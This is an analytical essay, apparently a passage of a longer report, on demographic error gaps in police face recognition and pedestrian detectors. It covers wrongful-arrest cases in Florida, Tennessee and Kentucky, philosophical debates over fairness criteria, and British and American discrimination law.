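Cognitec's software had an error rate about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men, a difference that a single figure for Black people would have hidden. The gaps were much smaller with Idemia's software, and the laboratory found none of them statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, so it could have missed real differences. At a lower threshold, where Idemia's overall error rate was 5 per cent, the rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.5 per cent for white people.

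Idemia's algorithm made no errors of either kind over a range of thresholds, but Cognitec's had no such range. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's algorithm returned no false matches but found only 92 per cent of the people in the database. It found 99 per cent of Asian men and 83 per cent of Black men, so the higher threshold removed the gap in false matches but created a gap in how often the algorithm missed people.

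Police chose to accept the false positives. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces raised the threshold to reduce bias, but reversed the change after the share of searches producing possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost matches were presumably false, so the fall does not show how many real suspects the police would have missed. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every possible match, and that it has bought a new algorithm.

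The laboratory tested a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which Cognitec has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that police inspectors still found bias in the algorithm that police were using in November 2026. The inspectors also found that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. The laboratory's photographs were mostly clear, so Idemia's perfect result may not hold for such images.

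Who the police search for also affects who appears as a false candidate, because the software usually returns someone from the same demographic group as the person searched for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of Cognitec's top false candidates and white men 4 per cent. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests, the shares were 9 per cent for Black women and 29 per cent for white men. The lower figure for Black women reflects their smaller share of the searches and does not mean that the algorithm was more accurate for them.

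### Live recognition on the street

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those on a police watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on video of the same volunteers in London and Cardiff. Most had walked past the cameras about ten times, on one of five sunny days.

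At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, a watchlist of 180,000 pictures produced seven false alerts. They involved an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman, and the rates for each group imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven. The laboratory considers the system equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This is a weak test of fairness, since with errors involving only three people, only a very large difference is likely to be significant. At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts. The rates were 2.67 per cent for Black women and zero for white people, and the differences between groups were significant. Real watchlists are usually much smaller, and the laboratory expects one of 18,000 to produce about a tenth as many false alerts. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory's earlier test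 of NEC software also found more false positives for Black people at low thresholds.

The share of watchlist members whom Corsight's software recognised varied with filming conditions, from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another in Piccadilly Circus. This range was slightly wider than the range between groups, from 86 per cent for white men to 94 per cent for Black men. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, so the National Physical Laboratory concludes that the day contributed to the apparent differences between groups. Comparing groups without accounting for location would therefore attribute some of its effect to the algorithm.

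### How much comes from the camera

The evidence suggests that differences in false non-match rates come mainly from how pictures are taken. NIST found that Black people had the lowest rates in standard mugshots, whereas people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates in poor-quality pictures taken at borders. In the Homeland Security tests, the effect of skin lightness varied from camera to camera, and in the British street test, recognition varied from day to day. A better algorithm still helps, because it can recognise people from worse pictures. On the same photographs, Idemia's algorithm found everyone at a threshold that produced no false matches, while Cognitec's missed 8 per cent.

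For false matches, most of the gap seems to come from the algorithm. In the mugshot study, bad exposure at most roughly tripled a group's false match rate, but changing the algorithm reduced Black women's rate from 34 times that of white men to less than 3 times. The British results also suggest this, since Cognitec's and Idemia's software searched with the same volunteers' pictures. It is less clear why some algorithms have smaller gaps than others. The results for Chinese algorithms suggest that training data matter, but Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier research in which balancing the number of people or images from each group did not produce equal accuracy.

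Photograph quality and the algorithm interact, so it would be misleading to assign each a separate percentage of the gap in error rates. Suppose a weak algorithm with poor photographs fails to match 2 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of another, a gap of 4 points. With good photographs, the same algorithm fails on 0.1 per cent of both groups. A strong algorithm with the poor photographs fails on 0.2 and 0.4 per cent. Better photographs would therefore remove the whole gap and a better algorithm 95 per cent of it, and these shares add up to more than 100 per cent. A border agency in this example could choose whichever repair was cheaper. A police force whose software gives high similarity scores to photographs of different Black women has less choice, because better lighting would leave most of the resulting gap in false matches in place.

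## Group or circumstance: which pedestrians are missed

A pedestrian detector can miss some groups more often than others, even though it only has to find people. Such a gap is easier to measure than to explain. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of people by day and 20 per cent at night, regardless of group. If one group makes a fifth of its journeys at night and another makes three fifths, the detector will miss 8 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second. Time of day is a confounder here, a factor linked to both the group and the errors. Better headlamps would shrink this gap, while more daytime training pictures of the second group would probably do nothing. Distance, pose and clothing can also cause gaps, and each needs a different fix.

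### Children and adults in street photographs

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, later published in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs. Two annotators independently judged from appearance whether each person was a child or an adult, and male or female, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. The skin-tone labels came from an earlier study and covered just one of the four sets.

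On average, the detectors missed about 44 per cent of the 591 children and 24 per cent of the 19,524 adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. They missed women 1.19 points more often than men. Overall, they missed light-skinned people 0.44 points more often than dark-skinned people, but this gap was not statistically significant.

The gap in miss rate between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night. The overall gap is smaller than both because time of day is a confounder. The night pictures in one set contain 21 per cent of all the adults in the study but only 12 per cent of the children. Pedestrians are harder to detect in night pictures, so these pictures raise the adults' average miss rate more than the children's and narrow the overall gap.

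The widening at night is weaker evidence than it looks, because that set's night pictures show only 68 children, and three percentage points of 68 is about two children. Rain seems to have raised the miss rate for both groups by about 11 points, though fewer than 300 pictures showed rain.

The skin-tone gap grew from 0.15 points by day to 3.16 at night. Light-skinned people were again missed more often, but the average night-time gap was not significant either. At night the detectors missed women 3.37 points more often than men. Li and colleagues link this to low brightness, but that doesn't explain why darkness would affect the detection of women more. Women are shorter on average, and darkness may make small figures especially hard to detect, but the researchers did not test this.

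### Size and distance

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to body size. They found that children and undetected people both tended to occupy small boxes in the image. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since children might be harder to detect for other reasons too.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found a similar gap with older methods. The 24 best detectors on a standard benchmark all missed children more often than adults, by about 7 points on average, although the test contained only about 40 children. Brandão suggested three causes: children are small, they run and bend down more than adults do, and they are rare in training pictures, partly because they spend the day at school. A sharper camera would help with the first cause, and more training pictures of children would help with the third. Li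 and colleagues removed up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test pictures and found that the gap remained. But the detectors had still learned mostly from adults, so the scarcity of children in training pictures could be part of the cause.

The 50-pixel rule also affects the comparison. A person of height H at distance D appears in the image with a height in pixels of

h = f × H / D

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 2,000, an adult of 1.75 metres is 50 pixels tall at 70 metres, and a child of 1.25 metres is 50 pixels tall at 50 metres. The test then includes adults up to 70 metres away but leaves out every child beyond 50. Children and adults at the same distance would probably show a larger gap than the one Li and colleagues measured.

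### Why studies of skin tone disagree

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that eight ready-made detectors performed worse on dark-skinned pedestrians than on light-skinned ones. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Under a strict rule for what counts as a detection, it averaged 67.1 per cent for light-skinned people and 55.9 per cent for dark-skinned people. Under a looser rule the gap nearly disappeared, with averages of 92.0 and 91.4 per cent.

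The strict rule requires an overlap of 0.75 between the detector's box and the true box around the person, and the looser rule requires 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left has an overlap of 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, so it counts as a detection under the looser rule but as an error under the strict one. Most of the gap therefore came from how well the boxes fitted, and a car may well brake for a person whose box is slightly off. Li and colleagues used the looser rule, which is one reason to expect a smaller gap in their results.

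Both studies relied on the same labelling effort, which left out the hardest cases. Wilson and colleagues kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, and excluded those whose skin tone the annotators could not determine. These criteria would often exclude a dark-skinned person in deep shadow, for whom skin tone might matter most.

The samples were also small. Wilson and colleagues tested on 100 dark-skinned people, 15 of them at night, and calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. Their detector did better on the dark-skinned people at night, but 15 people are too few to show much. When they gave dark-skinned people triple weight in training, average precision under the strict rule rose from 53.5 to 58.3 per cent for dark-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 per cent for light-skinned people,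 so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

The measured gap also depends on which detectors are tested. An early version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. Nearly all of that difference came from two of the eight detectors, which had gaps of 28 and 31 points, while none of the other six had a gap above 4. In the later version, the same two detectors missed fewer than 7 per cent of either group in dry weather. The early average does not describe any of the eight detectors, and it is not good evidence that detectors in general miss dark-skinned people more often.

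### What a simulator can hold fixed

Two photographs of different pedestrians rarely match in location, lighting and distance, but a simulator can swap one pedestrian for another without changing the rest of the scene. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested the DETR detector on both photographs and simulated images.

Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR on photographs from a collection called FACET. It generally did better on people with lighter skin, including when the researchers dimmed the pictures with software, which imitates dusk poorly. When they kept only pictures in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The result reversed because they had selected different pictures, which may also have differed in crowding or background.

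Researchers varied the fog and the pedestrian crossing the road in the driving simulator CARLA. Skin tone and sex made little difference, but the object detector DETR detected small bodies less well. The gap in its confidence between large and small bodies disappeared close to the car, where even a child occupies many pixels. This supports the explanation that detectors do worse on children than on adults because children appear smaller in the image.

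The largest difference in recall (the share of people found) between body sizes fell from 9.45 percentage points in clear air to 4.95 in the thickest fog. But detection generally worsened as the fog thickened, so the smaller gap did not benefit children.

The simulation used three figures for each sex and body size but only one for each skin tone, so any effect of skin tone could come from that one figure's shape or clothes. Only the figures' faces and hands were exposed. A simulator can show whether skin tone matters when everything else is equal, but it can't show how often dark-skinned people in a real city have to cross badly lit roads. If they do so more often than light-skinned people, they face a higher risk even if skin tone doesn't affect the detector.

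Written descriptions also let researchers keep a scene fixed while changing the pedestrian. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added a detail about the person, and asked language models whether the car should stop. A small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop 92 per cent of the time when the text gave no gender, 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was "paralysed". GPT-4o chose to stop nearly every time, with differences of about half a percentage point. The study involved no real car, and the errors were in decisions rather than detection, but they show that a system could detect all pedestrians equally well and still treat them unequally.

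### Pose and hidden legs

Pose affects detection even among people of similar size. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. Software worked out each person's pose from marked joints. The table gives the average gaps in miss rate at a score threshold of 0.25, where the detectors missed 22 per cent of people overall.

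| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Straight elbows | A bent elbow | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | The same feature visible | 4.7 |

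The gaps hardly changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, so small figure size does not explain them. The gap for people seen from the side is the most worrying, because that is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. The detectors also missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common in these pictures, so scarcity is unlikely to explain that gap.

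The study did not record age, but its results are relevant to Brandão's suggestion about posture. People were easier to detect with their knees bent and legs apart, as a running child's are. Hidden legs are more likely to make children harder to detect, since a car bonnet that hides an adult's knees may hide a small child up to the chest. Li and colleagues left out heavily hidden figures, so the age gap they found wouldn't include this effect. More training pictures of people behind obstacles might reduce it. If a child is completely hidden, the car has to slow down before the child comes into view.

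### Whether body size excuses the gap

Even if detectors miss children because of their size, and would miss an equally small adult just as often, that doesn't make the detectors fair to children. Similarly, a step at a shop's entrance fully explains why a wheelchair user can't get in, but it doesn't make the entrance fair. Comparing children with adults of the same size is useful to an engineer looking for a fault in the network, but less useful for judging a child's risk. Darkness can affect a pedestrian of any age, whereas being small is part of being a child, so adjusting for size leaves out what puts children in danger.

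Nobody is to blame for the fact that cameras show small things less clearly than large ones, but the carmaker chooses the camera, the threshold and how fast the car drives. A car that starts braking after half a second, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 21 metres from 50 km/h. If its detector reliably finds adults at 30 metres and children at 15, the car can stop in time for both at 30 km/h, but only for adults at 50 km/h. It is unfair to choose a speed that is safe only for people as easy to detect as adults. Driving more slowly near a school would protect the children without any change to the network.

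Children may also have a stronger claim to protection than adults, and Brandão notes that they do under many ethical theories. Protecting children requires detecting them, which a small gap between the miss rates for children and adults doesn't guarantee. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a detector called PRNet missed 61 per cent of children and about 44 per cent of adults, while Faster R-CNN missed 26 and 5 per cent. The gap is smaller with PRNet, but a child would be much safer with Faster R-CNN.

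### Evidence from commercial cars

These detectors are research networks, and the photographic tests used single images. Commercial cars run their makers' own software, combine many frames, and often add radar or lidar, so the miss rates above don't apply to them. But combining frames helps little if a child is too small in the image, because the child will be too small in every frame until the car is closer.

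Public tests of commercial cars mostly measure whether the car brakes, not what it detected. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove cars with automatic emergency braking towards dummies in daylight at 20 mph (32 km/h). The cars hit an adult dummy 60 per cent of the time and a child dummy 89 per cent of the time, according to The Verge Today (2019). But the child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, whereas the adult crossed in the open, so the test can't separate the effect of the child's size from that of the shorter warning.

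Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that cars avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions in tests, up from none in 2019. The 2025 tests used only an adult target, according to AAA's *Full Report* (2025), so they don't show whether children have benefited equally.

There is better evidence on lighting and clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. In the institute's tests with reflective strips, the researchers also dressed the adult dummy in white. On low beams, the Honda did not slow for it on an unlit road. The car cut its speed by an average of 95 per cent with some street lighting,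 but by only 62 per cent with twice as much. Clothing and lighting can therefore interact in ways that a test of either alone would miss.

The most direct evidence about children comes from the internal documents of Cruise, the robotaxi company whose car struck a toddler-sized dummy it had detected. InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue* quotes one document as stating that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children", and another passage as saying they might need to distinguish children from adults to do so. Cruise also compared its cars with human drivers in simulation and could not rule out that a fully autonomous car would have hit a child, according to Futurism. These are press accounts of selected documents, and they don't give miss rates for children and adults under the same conditions. To separate the effect of size from that of circumstance, testers would have to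 send child and adult dummies across the same open road at the same pace, and then out from between the same parked cars.

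## From unequal error to unequal harm

A group with a high error rate doesn't always suffer more harm. Its members may rarely encounter the system, or people may catch most of the mistakes before they do damage. The expected harm to a member of a group is roughly

expected harm = E × r × u × S

where E is exposure (how often the system is applied to that person in a year), r is the error rate, u is the chance that nobody corrects an error in time, and S is the severity of an uncorrected error.

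Suppose police software compares each member of group A with pictures of suspects 20,000 times a year. One comparison in a million produces a false match, one false match in 1,000 goes uncorrected, and each uncorrected one costs 30 days in jail. The yearly loss per person is

20,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 × 30 = 0.0006 days

or 600 days for every million people. If exposure, the error rate and the chance of no correction are each twice as high for group B, it loses 4,800 days per million. A test of the software alone would find a gap of two to one, but the gap in harm is eight to one.

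Multiplying averages can understate the harm when the factors rise together. Someone who can't afford bail stays in jail longer, and being in jail makes it harder to collect the work records or receipts that would show the mistake.

### A search among a million faces

A face search exposes everyone in the database, not only the people police already suspect. If N is the number of faces and FMR the false match rate, the expected number of false candidates is N × FMR. For a million faces and a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is

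1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If a group's false match rate is ten times higher and the database holds only members of that group, the search produces about 100 false matches instead of 10. If the search also finds the culprit, a candidate picked at random from the list has a 1 in 101 chance of being him, rather than 1 in 11.

Most databases contain several groups. Suppose the group with the higher false match rate makes up a fifth of a database of a million people, and false matches between groups are rare enough to ignore. A search for one of its members then produces 200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20 false candidates, and a search for anyone else produces 800,000 × 1/100,000 = 8. The first list is now only 2.5 times as long as the second. But when police search for someone from their own group, innocent members of the smaller group are still ten times as likely to appear on the list as innocent members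 of the larger group.

If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate a search returns is innocent. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a civil liberties group's lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, makes this point about FACES, a search system run by a Florida sheriff. In 2022 FACES held more than 38.5 million images, including driving-licence photographs, and at least 196 agencies could use it. It handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or 96,000 a year. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a person with one picture in FACES would wrongly come up as a candidate about once a year. Operators who look only at the highest scores would not see most of these matches.

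### The Jacksonville arrests

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. According to the ACLU of Florida, the face in these photographs was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU's lawyers believe, but have not established, that police used these photographs for the face recognition search. Photographing a screen adds glare and distorts colours, so the search picture may have had these defects as well as poor lighting.

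The investigator noted a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that the match is correct, so the best candidate can score 93 even when the culprit isn't in the database.

The investigator also requested licence-plate records covering three days around the incident, and no plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles. This was evidence in Dillon's favour, though he could have come in another car. The lawsuit alleges that the investigator left this out of his warrant request. It alleges that he also left out that the restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and that Dillon had told him by phone about a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. This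 is his lawyers' account, and the police may dispute it.

The manager had also picked Dillon's photograph out of six and said she was "100% percent sure". But the software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the video, and police had chosen the other five people to resemble Dillon. A witness who picks whoever looks most like the culprit will tend to repeat the software's mistake.

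Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80 per cent of the time, an innocent suspect whom police found by ordinary means 5 per cent of the time, and an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time. A candidate from the million-face search starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 10. An identification as informative as an ordinary one would multiply those odds by 80/5 = 16 and raise the probability of guilt to 62 per cent. But the search selects people who look like the culprit, so the identification multiplies the odds by only 80/50 = 1.6, and the probability is 14 per cent. The witness may sound equally sure in both cases. The ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up.

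Jalil Richardson's case was one of these. He lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, and became a suspect after someone reported a stolen vehicle in Jacksonville and police obtained video from a supermarket. Prosecutors said that an 85 per cent facial recognition match and two eyewitness identifications had given them probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). Futurism reports that Richardson had been clocked in at work hundreds of miles away, so his employer's records could have cleared him whatever the quality of the video.

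Action News Jax reports that Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail, while the ACLU of Florida says nearly three months. The longer figure probably includes his detention in Charlotte before extradition. Richardson says he also lost his job, his home and custody of two children (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*).

In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a third Jacksonville case. Deputies arrested a supermarket's assistant manager, whom Payne calls Nick, in front of his customers and charged him with trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. Payne blames both faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. The case cost Nick $45,000 and a court separated him from his daughter for a time, so days in jail are an incomplete measure of the severity of the harm.

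### Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after a face search led police in Fargo, North Dakota, to suspect her of bank thefts there. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her lawsuit alleges the police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence. Police would have needed to corroborate the match even if the photograph had been sharp, because a large enough database contains lookalikes.

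In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software matched the still to an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to another man's Facebook profile. At least one match had to be wrong. Osorio's lawsuit alleges that the two men looked very different and that Kilmer chose Osorio without further investigation. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

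### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

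A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish what Kilmer did. Other courts may find a trial judge's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Police policies already contained much the same rule. Florence's policy treats a match only as a lead, according to the lawsuit, and so does Jacksonville Beach's. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, includes a disclaimer about reliability with its results, as ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief* notes. The ruling's main practical effect may therefore be to make officers personally liable for ignoring a rule they already had.

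It is less clear that the ruling would have protected Dillon or Richardson, because in both cases police also had witnesses. A rule requiring *independent* corroboration would have helped them more. Detroit and Indiana come closer to such a rule. According to the ACLU of Florida, they prohibit arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

### How common such arrests are

The fifteen known cases aren't enough to calculate a rate, because the list is incomplete and there is no national count of searches to divide by. The list leaves out suspects who plead guilty or whose lawyers never learn of the search, and an arrest can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. If one FACES search in 10,000 ended in a wrongful arrest, that system alone would cause about ten a year.

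The cases are also weak evidence about differences between groups. The New York Times reported in August 2023 that all six people then known to have been arrested this way were Black. Higher false match rates could explain this, but so could more searches for Black suspects, more photographs of Black people in police databases, or officers who check matches less carefully when the suspect is Black. In the formula, the pattern could come from r, E or u. False matches can also lead to arrests of people outside the groups with the highest error rates, such as the man in the Jacksonville Beach footage, who was white.

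Case reports leave out the culprits whom police found only through a face search. They also can't show whether police who rely on such searches arrest more innocent people than police who rely on eyewitnesses alone.

### Why an unequal error rate might be unfair

Even without knowing how many people a system harms, we can ask whether it is fair to expose one group to more errors than another. The argument that it is unfair runs as follows:

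1. A false match can impose a serious burden on an innocent person.
2. The system produces false matches more often for innocent members of one group than for those of another.
3. Belonging to the first group does not make anyone deserve a greater risk.
4. It is unfair to impose unequal risks of a serious burden on innocent people without a good enough reason.
5. There is no good enough reason here.
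6. Therefore, using the system is unfair.

The arrests support the first premise, and tests can establish the second. Whether the fifth holds depends on what other algorithms are available. A police force has little excuse for keeping its algorithm if it could buy one with smaller gaps at a modest price. But if every available algorithm had the same gap and the police were searching for a kidnapped child, many people would accept the risk. The step from the second premise to the fourth is the most disputed, because a group's error rate may not be the risk that each member faces.

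### Long's and Hedden's objections

The philosopher Robert Long argued in 2021 that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. A false positive rate is an average over all the innocent people in a group, so it depends partly on who else belongs to the group. Suppose a system flags 20 of a group's 100 innocent members. If another 100 innocent people join the group and the system flags none of them, the rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but the 20 people already flagged are no better off.

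Brian Hedden, another philosopher, published a related argument the same year, based on coins of known bias. To illustrate it with invented numbers, imagine two rooms of 20 people, each with one coin. In room A, ten coins have a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and ten have a 10 per cent chance. In room B, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. A forecaster predicts heads for every coin that is more likely than not to land heads. On average, ten coins in each room land tails, and the forecaster wrongly predicted heads for one of those ten in room A and four in room B. The false positive rates are therefore 10 and 40 per cent, even though the forecaster used each coin's exact chance of landing heads and ignored which room it was in. It is hard to see how this is unfair to anyone in room B.

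Hedden's example is a convincing argument that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but it has less force for face recognition. Nobody could have predicted the coins in room B any better, whereas whether two photographs show the same person is already settled. In the British tests, a different algorithm made far fewer mistakes about the same volunteers, so the extra errors came from the software, not from chance.

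Hedden's coin example counts against every common fairness criterion except calibration, which requires, roughly, that a given score mean the same probability in every group. Face searches with unequal false match rates can also fail to meet this criterion. In the million-face example, a candidate above the threshold had a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit in one group and a 1 per cent chance in the other. An officer who gave both matches the same weight would be wrong more often about the second group. Someone who accepts Hedden's argument can therefore still call such a system unfair.

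### Hellman's defence of error rates

In 2020, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the relevance of error rates. Calibration concerns what officials should believe about a person, but officials also have to decide what to do, and that depends on how seriously they take each kind of mistake. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. Suppose a system wrongly accuses ten innocent people for every culprit it misses in one group, but only one for every culprit it misses in another. The people who run it appear to regard a false accusation as less serious when the accused belongs to the first group.

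Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness rather than proof. That seems right, because the ratio can differ for reasons unrelated to how anyone weighs the errors, such as how common culprits are in each group. The people who run the system should still explain an unequal ratio. For example, the British police forces that went back to a lower threshold may have had a good reason, but they were choosing who would be harmed.

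### When fairness criteria conflict

A model often cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups. This conflict became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

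Both sides could be right. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who really are positive. Let v be the share of flagged people who really are positive, and m the share of positives whom the system misses. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, pointed out that the false positive rate must then be

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Suppose v is 60 per cent and m is 30 per cent in both groups. A group with a base rate of 50 per cent then has a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 47 per cent, while a group with a base rate of 20 per cent has a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 12 per cent. The developers would have to let v or m differ between the groups to make the false positive rates equal.

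The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or if the predictions are perfect. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, so people who use risk scores have to choose between the criteria. The best face recognition algorithms are nearly perfect on good photographs, and all the gaps then shrink together. A supplier can't cite Chouldechova's result to excuse a large gap in false matches when a rival's product has hardly any false matches for anyone.

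### Failing the same people everywhere

Suppose ten employers each use a different program to screen applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified people, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers buy the same program, and it always gives the same answer about the same person, one qualified applicant in ten can't get a job with any of them, even though each employer's error rate is still 10 per cent.

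Kathleen Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that widespread use of the same algorithm adds a wrong that the error rate doesn't capture. In their view, an arbitrary decision by a single employer is usually not a serious moral problem, because the applicant can try elsewhere, but a widely used algorithm can shut the same person out of a whole range of opportunities for no good reason. Ten mistaken rejections usually do more damage to one person than one rejection each does to ten people who have nine other chances, even though the total number of mistakes is the same.

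The point also applies to face searches, although the harm there is suspicion instead of exclusion. A person whose face tends to score highly against many others may repeatedly become a false candidate in searches by every agency that uses the same system. Clearing the person's name in one case does not prevent the next match. For the same reason, a second agency that repeats the search with the same software and picture adds no evidence, but a different algorithm might expose the mistake.

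### Discrimination law

The law in Britain and the United States distinguishes intentional discrimination from neutral practices with unequal effects. A face search that uses one threshold for everybody is normally a neutral practice. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, such a practice is indirect discrimination, even if unintended, when it puts people who share a characteristic such as race or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation shows that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A police force could cite the aim of catching criminals, but it would also have to explain why it needed that threshold or that algorithm.

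The Act also requires public authorities to consider equality before they act. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had challenged South Wales Police over live face recognition in Cardiff. It held that the force had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force. The court also found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist.

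The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove it was. The duty is therefore useful to people who have no access to a supplier's data. It is weak, however, because it governs how an authority reaches a decision and not the result. A force that investigates, finds a gap and considers it properly may satisfy the duty and still use the software, although it could then face a claim of indirect discrimination.

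American protection against unintended effects is narrower, and the federal government has reduced it further. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that an unequal effect alone does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so a plaintiff must show a discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including most police forces, but since 2001 individuals have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against unequal effects through their own regulations, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give this low priority. That December the Justice Department removed liability for unintended effects from its Title VI regulations.

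Those changes did not repeal the laws Congress had passed for particular fields. In 2026 a worker can still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act over a hiring test that disproportionately rejects one group, and the employer must then show that the test is job-related and necessary. States can go further, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, regardless of intent.

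Neither law helps someone whom police arrest after a false match. Osorio is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He has to prove what the detective did in his case, but not that the software makes more mistakes about Black men, so his claim is easier to prove than one for discrimination. But if he wins, the detective will be liable for not checking the match, and the police can keep using an algorithm with the same gap in error rates.

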